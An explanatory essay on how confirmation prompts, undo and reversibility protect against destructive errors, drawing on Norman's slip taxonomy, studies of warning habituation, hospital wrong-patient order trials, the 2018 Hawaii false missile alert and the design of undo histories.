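# Confirmation prompts, undo and reversibility as safety features, and what removing them costs

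## How people err, and where an interface can prevent a loss

Programs protect people from destructive errors in two main ways. They can show a confirmation prompt, a question the person must answer before a command takes effect, or they can offer undo, a command that reverses the effect of an earlier one. Trash folders and saved copies serve much the same purpose as undo. Designers developed these features for people at keyboards and now also apply them to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services.

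Someone tidying a laptop has two folders side by side, "Reports 2023", which holds nothing of value, and "Reports 2024", which holds a year of current work. The person means to delete the older folder but deletes the newer one. They may lose a few seconds or a year's work, depending on how the mistake happened and on what the software does before and after the keystroke.

### Slips and mistakes

Much of the vocabulary for such accidents comes from Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (Norman, 1983) applied the idea to computer systems, describing a slip as a case where the user's intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. In a mistake, the action goes as intended, but the intention or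 plan is wrong. The person who meant "Reports 2023" and hit "Reports 2024" has slipped. Someone who deletes "Reports 2024" on purpose, wrongly believing that a copy is on the office server, has made a mistake. The disk looks the same after either error, but slips and mistakes require different safeguards.

Skilled people do not plan each movement. According to Norman, they rely on schemas, organised pieces of memory that hold the know-how for a practised sequence of actions. An intention activates a top-level schema, which activates others for the component steps, and each of those fires when the circumstances match its conditions well enough. Because the match does not have to be exact, the wrong schema can fire and cause a slip. Norman gives the example of driving from the university to the fish store, along a route almost identical to the drive home. If the schema for the turn-off is too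 weakly active at the junction, the driver follows the familiar route home instead.

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) identified three kinds of slip as the most relevant to design, and any of them can lead a user to delete the wrong folder.

In a capture error, a person means to do one thing but out of habit does a much more familiar one that begins the same way. Someone who has just deleted twenty old folders in a row with the same few keystrokes might delete the twenty-first too, even though they meant to open it and check it first. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, from a course on interface design, gives a well-known example from the text editor vi, where ":w" saves a file and ":wq" saves it and quits. A person who only wants to save can easily quit as well.

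In a description error, a person performs the intended action on the wrong object because their mental description of the target, such as "the reports folder", fits both objects. One person in Norman's 1981 collection threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket in another room. Both were open containers of about the right shape. These errors become more likely when the objects are more alike and more of them are visible, so a long list of near-identical folder names is close to a worst case.

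Mode errors occur when someone mistakes which mode a system is in, a mode being a state that changes what a control does. The University of Alberta's *Human Error* gives the example of vi, where pressing the letter l moves the cursor in one mode and types an l in the other. When people delete files, their location in the file system often acts like a mode. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2007) describe someone who deletes a file while in the wrong directory, using a command that would have been harmless in the right one. Norman's 1981 paper gives the most serious example, an experimental text editor in which typing the word "edit" as text while in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage.

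How often each kind of error happens is poorly known. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection, but declined to publish percentages because observers are selective in what they record. The MIT lecture gives a 1–5% chance of error at any given step of a learned procedure, and attributes perhaps 60% of all errors to slips and lapses (failures of memory, such as forgetting a step). It warns that both figures depend heavily on context, and they are best read as orders of magnitude. Even at 1%, a person would make about one error in every hundred routine steps, and a hundred steps take little time at a keyboard.

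Practice does not prevent slips. According to Norman, skilled people make more of them than novices because they act without paying attention to each step, while novices are more prone to mistakes. Telling people to concentrate harder doesn't help either, since skilled work is fast because it runs without conscious attention. In a separate commentary, Norman argued that human error is at least as predictable as electrical noise, and that designers should deal with both by changing the system. He cited an August 1989 news report that Exxon had fired a computer operator for erasing copies of thousands of documents, some with potentially important information on the Alaskan oil spill. The operator replied that none of the tapes had a "Do Not Destroy" label. Norman acknowledged that the report had too little detail to establish what had happened, but thought that in a well-designed system the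 tapes' survival would not have depended on a label.

### Where an interface can act

A designer who takes that advice can make the error hard to commit, ask for confirmation before the act, or allow the act to be reversed afterwards. *054 Forgiveness*, an entry in a pocket handbook of design principles, ranks these measures in that order, with safety nets for errors that get past all three. But the measures don't all catch the same errors, which weakens the case for ranking them.

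Making an error hard to commit works mainly against slips, because it removes the similarities that lead to them. To prevent capture errors, MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), an earlier version of the lecture, advises designers to avoid very common sequences that begin identically. To prevent description errors, designers should make different things look different and keep dangerous commands far from common ones. Outlook 2003 broke the second rule by putting Remove in the same menu as Open and Save As for email attachments, and undo could not restore a removed attachment. Google broke it in 2016 when it replaced Gmail's "Send and Archive" button, right beside the normal reply button, with an April Fools' button called Mic Drop, for which it later apologised. Mode errors call for fewer modes, or for an indicator where the person is already looking. The light on the Caps Lock key is a poor indicator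 because nobody looks at it while typing.

None of this does much for the person who wrongly believes the server has a copy. That person wants "Reports 2024" gone and will find the delete command wherever the designer puts it. Norman's "sensibility check", in which the program compares a request with what is normal, is a partial exception. A bank's software could question a transfer of a million dollars from a customer who usually sends a thousand. Similarly, a file manager could flag a folder whose contents the person edited that morning. But this check works only when a request looks unusual, and many mistaken deletions look routine.

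Confirmation prompts catch fewer errors than their popularity suggests. Norman explains why with two examples of closing a window unintentionally. In the first, a writer who wants a capital W presses Command instead of Shift, which triggers the shortcut for closing the window. Nobody typing the word "We" expects a dialog box, so when one appears, the surprised writer notices the slip at once and cancels. In the second, the writer decides to close some temporary notes without saving them, but gives the command while a different window is active. This time the writer expects the dialog box, accepts it without reading it, and loses the work in the other window. Norman counts the second case as partly a slip and partly a mistake, which suggests that the two can be hard to separate in practice.

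Whether a prompt helps, then, depends on whether it comes as a surprise. *042 Errors*, from the same handbook, lists confirmations among the remedies for slips in general, which seems too generous. If the person brushes the Delete key while trying to rename "Reports 2024", a prompt will very likely save the folder. If the person is deleting folders and picks the wrong one, they expect the prompt. Norman observes that people at this moment attend to the action and not to its object, so they confirm that they want to delete. Only a prompt that displays the folder's name prominently, to someone who reads it, has a chance of exposing this description error. In a capture error, the person can answer the prompt out of habit too. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a person who clicks Close on a document after an hour of editing and then, without thinking, clicks Yes when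 a dialog box asks whether to close without saving. Prompts that appear often also lose their effect, because people learn to answer them without reading them. Norman calls warning messages "surprisingly ineffective" against mistakes, as opposed to slips, because the person has already decided.

Reversing an action avoids these limits because nobody has to recognise the error in advance. It restores "Reports 2024" equally well after a capture error, a description error, a mode error or a false belief about the server. Norman describes undo as perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the impact of errors. MIT's lecture also says reversibility is generally a far better solution than confirmation, though for different reasons: confirmation dialogs slow people down, and frequent users learn to click through them by habit.

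Reversal does require the person to notice the error in time. Norman's 1981 paper explains that to catch a slip, the mind has to compare what happened with what the person intended, at the same level of description. A driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror said "window" instead and kept repeating the request, apparently because the driver was checking the pronunciation of the word rather than the choice of word. Another person poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and realised only on going to pour coffee. Likewise, the keystrokes that delete "Reports 2024" are typed correctly, so the person may not discover the loss until they look for a file next week. A mistake can stay hidden for longer, since the person has no reason to look until they can't find the supposed copy on the server. Undo that covers only the last command, or lasts only until the program closes, can't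 reverse errors discovered this late.

### What deletion does to stored data

How much time a person has to recover a deleted folder depends on what the computer did with it. A disk stores the contents of files in blocks, and separately stores directories, which list file names and lead to the records of where each file's blocks are. Deletion mostly changes the directories. When the person drags "Reports 2024" to the Trash, the system typically moves the folder's entry from one directory to another and leaves the contents alone.

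Emptying the Trash, or using a delete command that skips it, goes further. The system removes the file's name from the directory and, if no other name leads to the same file, marks its blocks as free for new data. The year of work may still be on the disk, where ordinary programs cannot find it but recovery software that scans the blocks sometimes can. The reports are permanently lost once the system writes other data into their blocks. This may happen within minutes or not for months, and some reports may be destroyed while others survive. Data on solid-state drives is often lost sooner, because operating systems commonly send the drive a list of freed blocks, which the drive may then erase in the background.

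An action is reversible if the person or program that took it can fully restore the earlier state. Moving "Reports 2024" to the Trash is reversible. A completed payment can't be erased, but the seller can make up for it with a refund, which is called a compensating action. An action is irreversible if it can be neither reversed nor compensated for, such as when a program overwrites the only copy of the reports.

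The boundaries between these classes depend partly on design. Gmail lets people undo a seemingly irreversible act, sending an email, by delaying the message for several seconds, as Matuschak points out in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*. Norman similarly proposes that when someone closes a document and chooses not to save it, the program could quietly keep the contents and offer to restore them the next time that person opens the file.

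Two early sets of design rules said that users should generally be able to reverse their actions. *Eight Golden Rules*, by Goetz, quotes the sixth of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's eight rules, "as much as possible, actions should be reversible". The rule covers both single actions and groups of actions, and its purpose is to let people explore unfamiliar options without anxiety. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen included "user control and freedom" among his ten heuristics for judging interfaces, meaning that people should have the final say over the system and an easy way out of anything they did not want.

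Some actions can't be made reversible, and Norman advises making those harder to do. UC Irvine's *Error avoidance*, a short list of design guidelines, recommends that the program warn the person and request a second confirmation, without making "yes" the default answer. On the laptop, the prompt should therefore appear when the person empties the Trash. Dragging "Reports 2024" into the Trash needs no prompt, since the person can drag it out again.

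## Confirmation prompts: what they catch and why people stop reading them

Suppose "Reports 2024" is in the Trash by accident and the user chooses Empty Trash. Before deleting anything, the program opens a dialog box and waits for a reply. The box contains a question, such as "Permanently delete 214 items?", and two buttons, one to delete the files and one to cancel. One of the buttons is highlighted, and pressing Return has the same effect as clicking it.

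The wording of a confirmation prompt determines what the person can check. "Are you sure?" gives them nothing to compare with what they meant to do. A prompt that shows a folder's name or the date it was last changed gives someone who picked the wrong folder a chance to notice. These details need to be in the main text because people rarely go looking for them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of how people responded to browser security warnings, found that they clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, and that nobody in the sample opened the "Technical Details" in Firefox's version.

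Highlighting one button as the default also affects what people choose. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed 150 university students in two countries different versions of a website's request to use cookies. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often. Accepting cookies matters much less than destroying files, but the result supports the guideline that "yes" should not be the default answer to an irreversible deletion.

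Even a well-worded prompt with a safe default catches few kinds of mistake. Norman observed that people confirm the action they meant without rechecking its object, so a plain yes-or-no question mostly catches commands they never meant to give. Adding the folder's name does not help someone who wrongly believes the server has a copy, because "Reports 2024" is the name they expect to see. The prompt could correct that belief only by showing a fact that contradicts it, for example that the program can find no backup.

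### The case against routine questions

The best-known argument against confirmation prompts comes from Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, and his son Aza, also an interface designer. Aza's article in *A List Apart*, "Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo", explains that people turn any sequence they repeat into a habit. This is mostly good, because it spares them from thinking about trivial steps. But someone who often closes a program and clicks OK comes to do both as a single action, so when OK is the wrong answer, they click it before they have considered the question.

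Raskin then considered two ways to fix the warning. A designer could make it more alarming, with a blinking screen and a loud noise, but Raskin thought people would only dismiss it faster. A designer could also require a reply that people can't give by habit. The online game Guild Wars, for example, made players type a character's name before deleting the character. Raskin objected that players then concentrate on the typing and still don't ask themselves whether they want the character gone. He also called such checks slow and annoying, though he conceded that this hardly matters for something as infrequent as deleting a character. He advised replacing the warning with undo, as Gmail did for deleted messages. Google Calendar had a warning but no undo, and Raskin had sometimes deleted the wrong event there and couldn't find out which one it was.

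Platt (2005), in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, went further and called confirmation "completely ineffective". Platt, a programming teacher and author, asked whether readers had ever said "Whoa!" and clicked No. Platt argued that moving a file to the Windows Recycle Bin should need no prompt, because restoring the occasional wrong file takes less effort than answering a question every time. Emptying the bin is a harder case, but Platt did not want a prompt there either. The menu placed "Empty Recycle Bin" next to "Explore", so a slip of the mouse could trigger it, and Platt thought the prompt existed only to make up for that. A better design would give the command its own special action, or have the bin delete files automatically after a set period.

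Some readers who commented on the article at A List Apart had good objections. One had scrolled a line too far on a phone and deleted a contact, with no warning or undo, and said that even a warning is better than nothing. Another used a shared text editor. If someone deletes a passage and a colleague types in its place, it is unclear what undo should restore or who should be able to use it. A third complained that the article ignored privacy, development time and storage space, all of which can count against keeping deleted data.

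Despite these objections, the Raskins' main claim still holds for one person's own files, where a prompt takes a little attention every time and undo takes none until someone needs it. The objections matter more where undo is missing or can't reverse the effect. Platt wrote that with good undo, emptying the bin would be the only destructive operation left in the system. That may be roughly true of a file manager, but a program that pays invoices or broadcasts public warnings has others, and its designer may have to choose between a prompt and no safeguard at all. A defender of prompts would add that these occasions are rare, so people shouldn't form a habit of dismissing the prompt.

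### Evidence that attention fades

Habituation is the fading of attention to a signal that keeps recurring and usually needs no action. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) looked for signs of it in a field experiment that showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve variations. Polite requests and button texts that pointed to a voluntary decision made people less likely to consent, contrary to earlier findings in social psychology. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. Böhme and Köpsell also used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered replies from automatic ones. They concluded that people had become habituated to compulsory dialogs, presumably through licence agreements, and blindly accepted whatever looked like one. The role of habituation is an inference,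 because the experiment varied the dialog's appearance and wording but not how often people had seen such dialogs before.

Akhawe and Felt's browser data are hard to square with the view that nobody heeds warnings. They counted 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013, and the share that people clicked through varied widely:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
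| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. Part of the variation probably reflects how often each warning was right. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a list of dangerous sites and produced almost no false alarms, whereas certificate warnings often appeared only because a server was badly configured. People who keep seeing false alarms have good reason to stop paying attention.

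The gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings is partly due to how repeat visits are counted. By default, Firefox didn't repeat the warning for a site the person had already accepted, while Chrome showed it on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, and Chrome nine in ten, for the same behaviour. They also suspected that Chrome's extra warnings made people pay less attention.

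Chrome's figures for different kinds of certificate error give some support for this. The most common error, a certificate from an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through 57%. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt considered this consistent with warning fatigue. The evidence is only suggestive, because the errors differ in more than frequency. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked normally before, and the surprise alone could make people pause.

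Telemetry of this kind can't easily show what happens to one person who sees the same warning again and again. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) studied this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones. EEJournal's *mris show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015) mentions a "large overall drop" after 13 exposures. Anderson and colleagues also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown, and found that the response to it faded much less. A second experiment, using mouse tracking, gave a similar result. The samples were small. The group's later journal article, *From Warning to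 Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), used 25 people for the imaging and 80 for the mouse tracking.

Reduced activity in the visual areas means the brain is doing less work on a familiar picture, but it doesn't prove that the person will give a wrong answer. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tried to connect the drop in brain activity to people's responses. They first scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

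Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week field experiment using an Android app store they had built, which they told students had no connection with the research team. Each weekday the students chose three of ten apps to install and rank. Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to refuse any app that asked for permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. At the start, the 102 students in the analysis refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

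This is strong evidence that people stop heeding prompts in everyday use, especially since the students saw only about five a day. Some of the decline may have another cause. Presumably nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have read the warning and concluded that the danger was not real. That can't be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to both groups and the changing design still made a difference of 21 percentage points. The setting may also understate the problem for file deletion. More than a third of the students' warnings called for a refusal, whereas nearly every deletion prompt deserves a yes, so a habit of agreeing should form more easily. (The users of AI agents, similarly, approve nearly every action that the agents propose.)

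Habituation also makes naming the object in the question less effective. In an online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people clicked through a rapid series of identical dialogs before the message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. A person who has just confirmed twenty deletions could easily miss "2024" in the twenty-first prompt.

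People may ignore even a rare prompt because they are used to ignoring other messages. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, on whether habituation spreads from one kind of message to another. According to the paper, people who have learned to disregard everyday notifications can be deeply habituated to a security warning they have never seen before, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker when the warning looked different from a notification or required a different kind of response. A designer who adds a single prompt for irreversible deletion would therefore do well to make it look unlike other programs' dialog boxes, since users bring habits from those.

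### Typing, waiting and other stronger checks

Requiring extra clicks seems to do little to stop people from saying yes too quickly. Chrome users got past malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that any further clicks just carry it out. They did not design their study to test this, so a larger obstacle might still deter people.

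A prompt that requires typing the object's name works differently, because the correct reply depends on the object. If someone means to delete "Reports 2023" but has selected "Reports 2024", and types the name they have in mind, the program detects the mismatch they missed and refuses. But this works only if they type from memory. If the dialog reads "Type Reports 2024 to continue", they can copy the name while thinking about its spelling, much as Raskin feared.

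The best test of re-entry comes from hospitals, where clinicians order drugs and tests by computer, sometimes in the wrong patient's record. This is often a description error, like deleting the wrong folder. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with three groups, covering 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. The control group worked as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and clicked once to verify the identity, while the third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

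To count wrong-patient orders, Adelman and colleagues searched the ordering system for cases where a clinician placed an order, withdrew it within ten minutes, and placed it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. They checked 223 of these events, and 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year at an average hospital, but Adelman and colleagues estimated 5,246 in 2009 across four hospitals.

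In the trial, the single click reduced the odds of an error by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entering the patient's details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The click probably prevented some errors, although its true effect could be close to zero. Re-entry clearly did better, which counts against Raskin's view that such a check is little better than an ordinary warning.

It is less clear how re-entry works. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a later eight-week project in which clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and near misses fell by 35%. It also reports that staff mentioned the check made them aware of a wrong patient even before they typed anything. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from making people stop and look, with the program's comparison of the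 typed details as a backstop.

A forced delay makes people stop without requiring them to type. Five emergency departments in New York made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reported that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Clinicians also backed out of about 1 in 200 ordering sessions because they had selected the wrong patient. Platt asked whether anyone ever clicks No. People do, at least when a prompt shows them something they can recognise as wrong and stays up long enough for them to see it. The 30% reduction is weaker evidence than Adelman's because it comes from comparing periods before and after the change, and other things may have changed too.

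All these checks take time. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial and about 4 seconds for experienced users in the later project. The New York delay took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented, partly because physicians tended to take longer than the minimum 2.5 seconds.

Some hospitals have achieved similar reductions without a confirmation prompt. Newborns in intensive care used to have temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When one hospital added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. Interface designers recommend the same remedy for description errors, which is to make different things look different. Photographs may help for the same reason. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*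 covers 2.56 million orders and links a photograph at the top of the record with significantly fewer errors. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system. Neither photograph study was a randomised trial, and patients with photographs may differ from those without.

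Other plausible safeguards have failed. US guidance once recommended that clinicians have only one patient's record open at a time, because many reported ordering in the wrong record after switching between records to deal with an interruption. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) tested this limit in a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and found no reduction in errors. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the revised guidance drops the limit and strongly recommends photographs, and that the limit had led clinicians to risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login.

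Only part of the hospital evidence applies to deleting files. In both settings, busy people choose from lists of similar names and sometimes pick the wrong one. But clinicians usually know something about the patient without reading the screen, such as a rough age, whereas many people asked to re-enter a folder's exact name would have to copy it. Adelman's measure also includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes, while people may not discover a wrong deletion for weeks. And re-entry would not stop the person who believes there is a copy on the server, because they would type "Reports 2024" correctly. The 40% figure is therefore an optimistic estimate for slips in which someone picks the wrong folder, and a poor guide to lost files in general.

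### A second person, and the Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile by phone, television and radio. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the initial findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

The night shift supervisor ran a surprise drill on the day shift as it took over. At 8:05 a.m. the supervisor phoned the incoming officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which was not in the script. One officer opened the alert software and chose a template from a drop-down menu that contained both live and test alerts. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want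 to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and the alert went out at 8:07.

The question was the same for tests and live alerts, and the software did not show the text of the message again. Tests and live alerts also shared an interface and a login. The agency had drilled regularly for months, and each drill was supposed to end with a test alert, so officers had plenty of practice answering yes to this question.

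But habit may not have caused the error. The officer later said they heard "this is not a drill", missed the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not judge whether this was true. The FCC's final report accepted it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, the officer made a mistake, and would have said yes however clearly the prompt stated that the alert was live. If the officer had instead meant to send a test and chosen the wrong template, a prompt that displayed the message and looked different for live alerts might have exposed the slip, but the agency's actual prompt was of little use in either case.

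The alert could not be undone either. The agency cancelled it at 8:12, but this only signalled equipment to stop retransmitting it and did not remove it from phones that already had it. Nobody had prepared a correction, and the agency did not send one over the same systems until 8:45.

Wiley thought the most important gap in the safeguards was that one person could send the alert alone. A second person who doesn't share the false belief can catch a mistake that typing and waiting would not. In Hawaii, other officers in the room had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill, so any of them would probably have refused to approve the alert. Similarly, an office colleague might know that the server has no copy of "Reports 2024".

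Hawaii's own investigation blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The agency decided to require two officers to validate every transmission, and asked its supplier to distinguish tests more clearly from live alerts. The FCC also advised other agencies to involve a second person and use separate test environments and a confirmation prompt, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The two-officer rule would delay the warning of a real attack until a second officer agreed. It also applies to tests, so officers will mostly use it when nothing is at stake, and the second approval could become as automatic as the first.

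## Undo: command histories, saved states and their limits

By the time Hawaii's agency cancelled its alert, the message was already on people's phones, and no command could have removed it. Undo is easier in an editing program because everything the user changes is inside the program, which can reverse the changes if it keeps a good enough record of them.

### Where undo came from

Several groups invented undo independently. The earliest known version was in FRESS, the File Retrieval and Editing System, which Brown University began developing in 1968. FRESS saved every edit in a shadow copy of the file's data, and users could go back one step. By 1971 Warren Teitelman had built an undo function into the Programmer's Assistant, a tool for programmers at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Bravo, a text editor from the Xerox PARC research centre, had an Undo command in 1974. Undo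 was still far from standard in 1976, when Lance Miller and John Thomas of IBM wrote that it would be useful to let people "take back" at least their last command.

Apple did much to make undo standard. Larry Tesler moved there from Xerox PARC in 1980, and he and Bill Atkinson argued for an undo command on the Lisa computer. Atkinson persuaded the Lisa's application developers to include one level of undo and redo, but could not get them to include more. When the Macintosh followed, Apple told developers to put Undo first in the Edit menu. Some editors on shared computers, such as Emacs, already let people undo many steps, but a single step remained the norm on personal computers until the early 1990s.

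### Inverse operations and saved states

A program can undo a command either by carrying out the inverse operation or by restoring a saved state.

A program can undo inserting a word by deleting it, and undo moving a shape two centimetres left by moving it two centimetres right. It needs to store very little for commands like these. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (Prakash and Knister, 1994) points out that undoing a deletion requires storing more. To reverse "delete the character at position 10", the program has to know which character was there, so it stores the character with the command. If someone deletes a chapter, the program has to store the whole chapter.

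Some commands have no inverse unless the program saves the old values. If someone brightens a photograph until the palest areas turn pure white, darkening it by the same amount leaves those areas a flat grey, because their original differences in brightness are gone. Inverse operations also rely on the original command having worked correctly. If a bug made "move left" also scramble the shape, moving it right would put the scrambled shape back in its old place.

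Restoring a saved state avoids both problems, because it works the same way whatever the command did. But a hundred full copies of a 10-megabyte document take up a gigabyte, so most programs save only the part that a command changes. If the programmer overlooks something the command affects, such as a page count or a cross-reference, undo leaves it wrong without warning. A program can also save just the starting state and rerun every command except the last. This takes little space, but it gets slower as the commands accumulate, and it fails if any command gives a different result the second time.

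### Undoing the last command, and undoing the undo

The simplest arrangement is linear undo. The program keeps its commands in a list, in order, and undo always removes the effect of the latest one still in force. Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984) described such programs with what they called a script model. The active script is the list of commands that produced the current document, and the pending script holds the commands that the person has undone and could still redo. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, illustrate it with a person who types two words, undoes the second and then redoes it:

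| Action | Active script | Pending script | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hi" | "hi" | empty | hi |
| Type "everybody" | "hi", "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |
| Undo | "hi" | "everybody" | hi |
| Redo | "hi", "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |

If the user enters a new command after an undo, most programs discard the undone commands. Vitter (1984), in *US&R*, proposed keeping them as a separate branch of a tree. A redo can then be ambiguous, so the program lists the possible meanings and prompts the user to choose one.

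Programs also differ in what a second undo does. In the text editor vi, it restores the change, so repeated undos switch between two versions. In many newer programs, it undoes the change before that. Emacs adds each inverse operation to the end of the history as if it were an ordinary command, so people can later undo their undos and get back to any earlier version.

Mancini and colleagues show that this variety has a logical cause. No useful program can fully meet the requirement, which seems natural, that undo cancel whatever came just before it, including another undo. Suppose a program did, and a person could give either command A or command B from the same starting state. In both cases, one undo returns the program to the starting state, and a second undo must cancel the first, restoring the result of A in one case and of B in the other. But the second undo is the same command given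 in the same state, so the program has to respond the same way in both cases. A and B must therefore have the same result. Since this holds for any two commands, the program can have at most two states, too few to be useful.

Real programs avoid the contradiction because their full state includes the history as well as the visible document. An undo restores the document but changes the history, and the next undo depends on that history. People can't see this from the document, which may be one reason they find undo hard to predict. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Microsoft Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some contexts.

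### Undoing an earlier command

Linear undo is awkward when the error lies several steps back, because the person has to give up all the good work since then. Selective undo removes one earlier command and keeps the later ones. In the script model, the program could delete the command from the active script and run the rest again, but the later commands may no longer mean the same thing.

Suppose a document contains the text "ab", with positions counted from 0. Command 1 inserts X at position 0, giving "Xab". Command 2 inserts Y at position 2, between the a and the b, giving "XaYb". The user now wants to undo only command 1 and expects "aYb". But if the program starts again from "ab" and runs command 2 unchanged, it inserts Y at position 2, which is now the end of the text, giving "abY".

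The program has to correct the position. X had pushed everything after it one place to the right, so without X, command 2 should insert Y at position 2 − 1 = 1, which gives "aYb". Prakash and Knister turn this into a general rule for swapping two neighbouring commands. Their rule covers a first command that inserts a character at position p and a second that inserts one at position q. If q is greater than p + 1, the second command would have used q − 1 without the first. If q is less than p, the second command stays the same, and the first moves to p + 1 when the program puts it after the second.

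Instead of replaying commands, the program could apply the inverse of command 1 to the current text. That works here, since deleting the character at position 0 of "XaYb" leaves "aYb". But an inverse can need correcting too. In an example adapted from Prakash and Knister, one person inserts x at position 3 of "abcd", giving "abcxd", and another then inserts y at position 0, giving "yabcxd". The uncorrected inverse of the first command would delete the character at position 3, which is now c, so the program has to delete the character at position 4 instead.

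Prakash and Knister's method undoes an earlier command by swapping it with each later one in turn. To undo command A in the history A, B, C, the program works out what A would have been if it had come after B, and then after C as well. It then carries out the inverse of that version. It doesn't need to undo and redo B and C, so nobody sees their work vanish and reappear.

Sometimes two commands can't be reordered, as when one draws a circle and the next resizes it. Prakash and Knister call this a conflict, and under their method users can't undo the first command until someone has undone the second. They also count edits to the same or neighbouring characters as a conflict, as when someone inserts Y directly after X.

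Ignoring conflicts between commands can produce results that never existed before. Prakash and Knister describe a circle with a radius of 6. One command doubles the radius to 12, and the next sets it to 4. If the program undoes only the doubling by halving the current radius, the result is 2, a size the circle never had. If the user then undoes the second command, the program restores the radius from before that command, which was 12, so the circle is twice its original size even though both commands have been undone.

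### Several users, and what they intend

Selective undo is necessary when people share a document. Suppose Ann makes a change, two colleagues edit other paragraphs, and Ann presses undo. Linear undo would reverse a colleague's edit, which Ann may not know about. Prakash and Knister's program labels each command with the name of the person who gave it and undoes only Ann's last one. In an earlier report, *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work*, they argued that people are more likely to make accidental errors in shared work because they don't fully know what the others intend.

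One reader of Aza Raskin's article on undo asked what should happen when someone deletes a passage and a colleague types in its place. Under Prakash and Knister's rules for text, the two edits conflict, so the first person can't undo the deletion until the colleague's text is gone. This protects the colleague's work, but it can seem pointless, because the first person could retype the passage. Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, concluded that designers should think of undo as a user's intention to support, not a command to implement. They recommended that a program never block an undo if the person could get the same effect by ordinary editing. Prakash and Knister write that their experience with a group text editor supports this principle.

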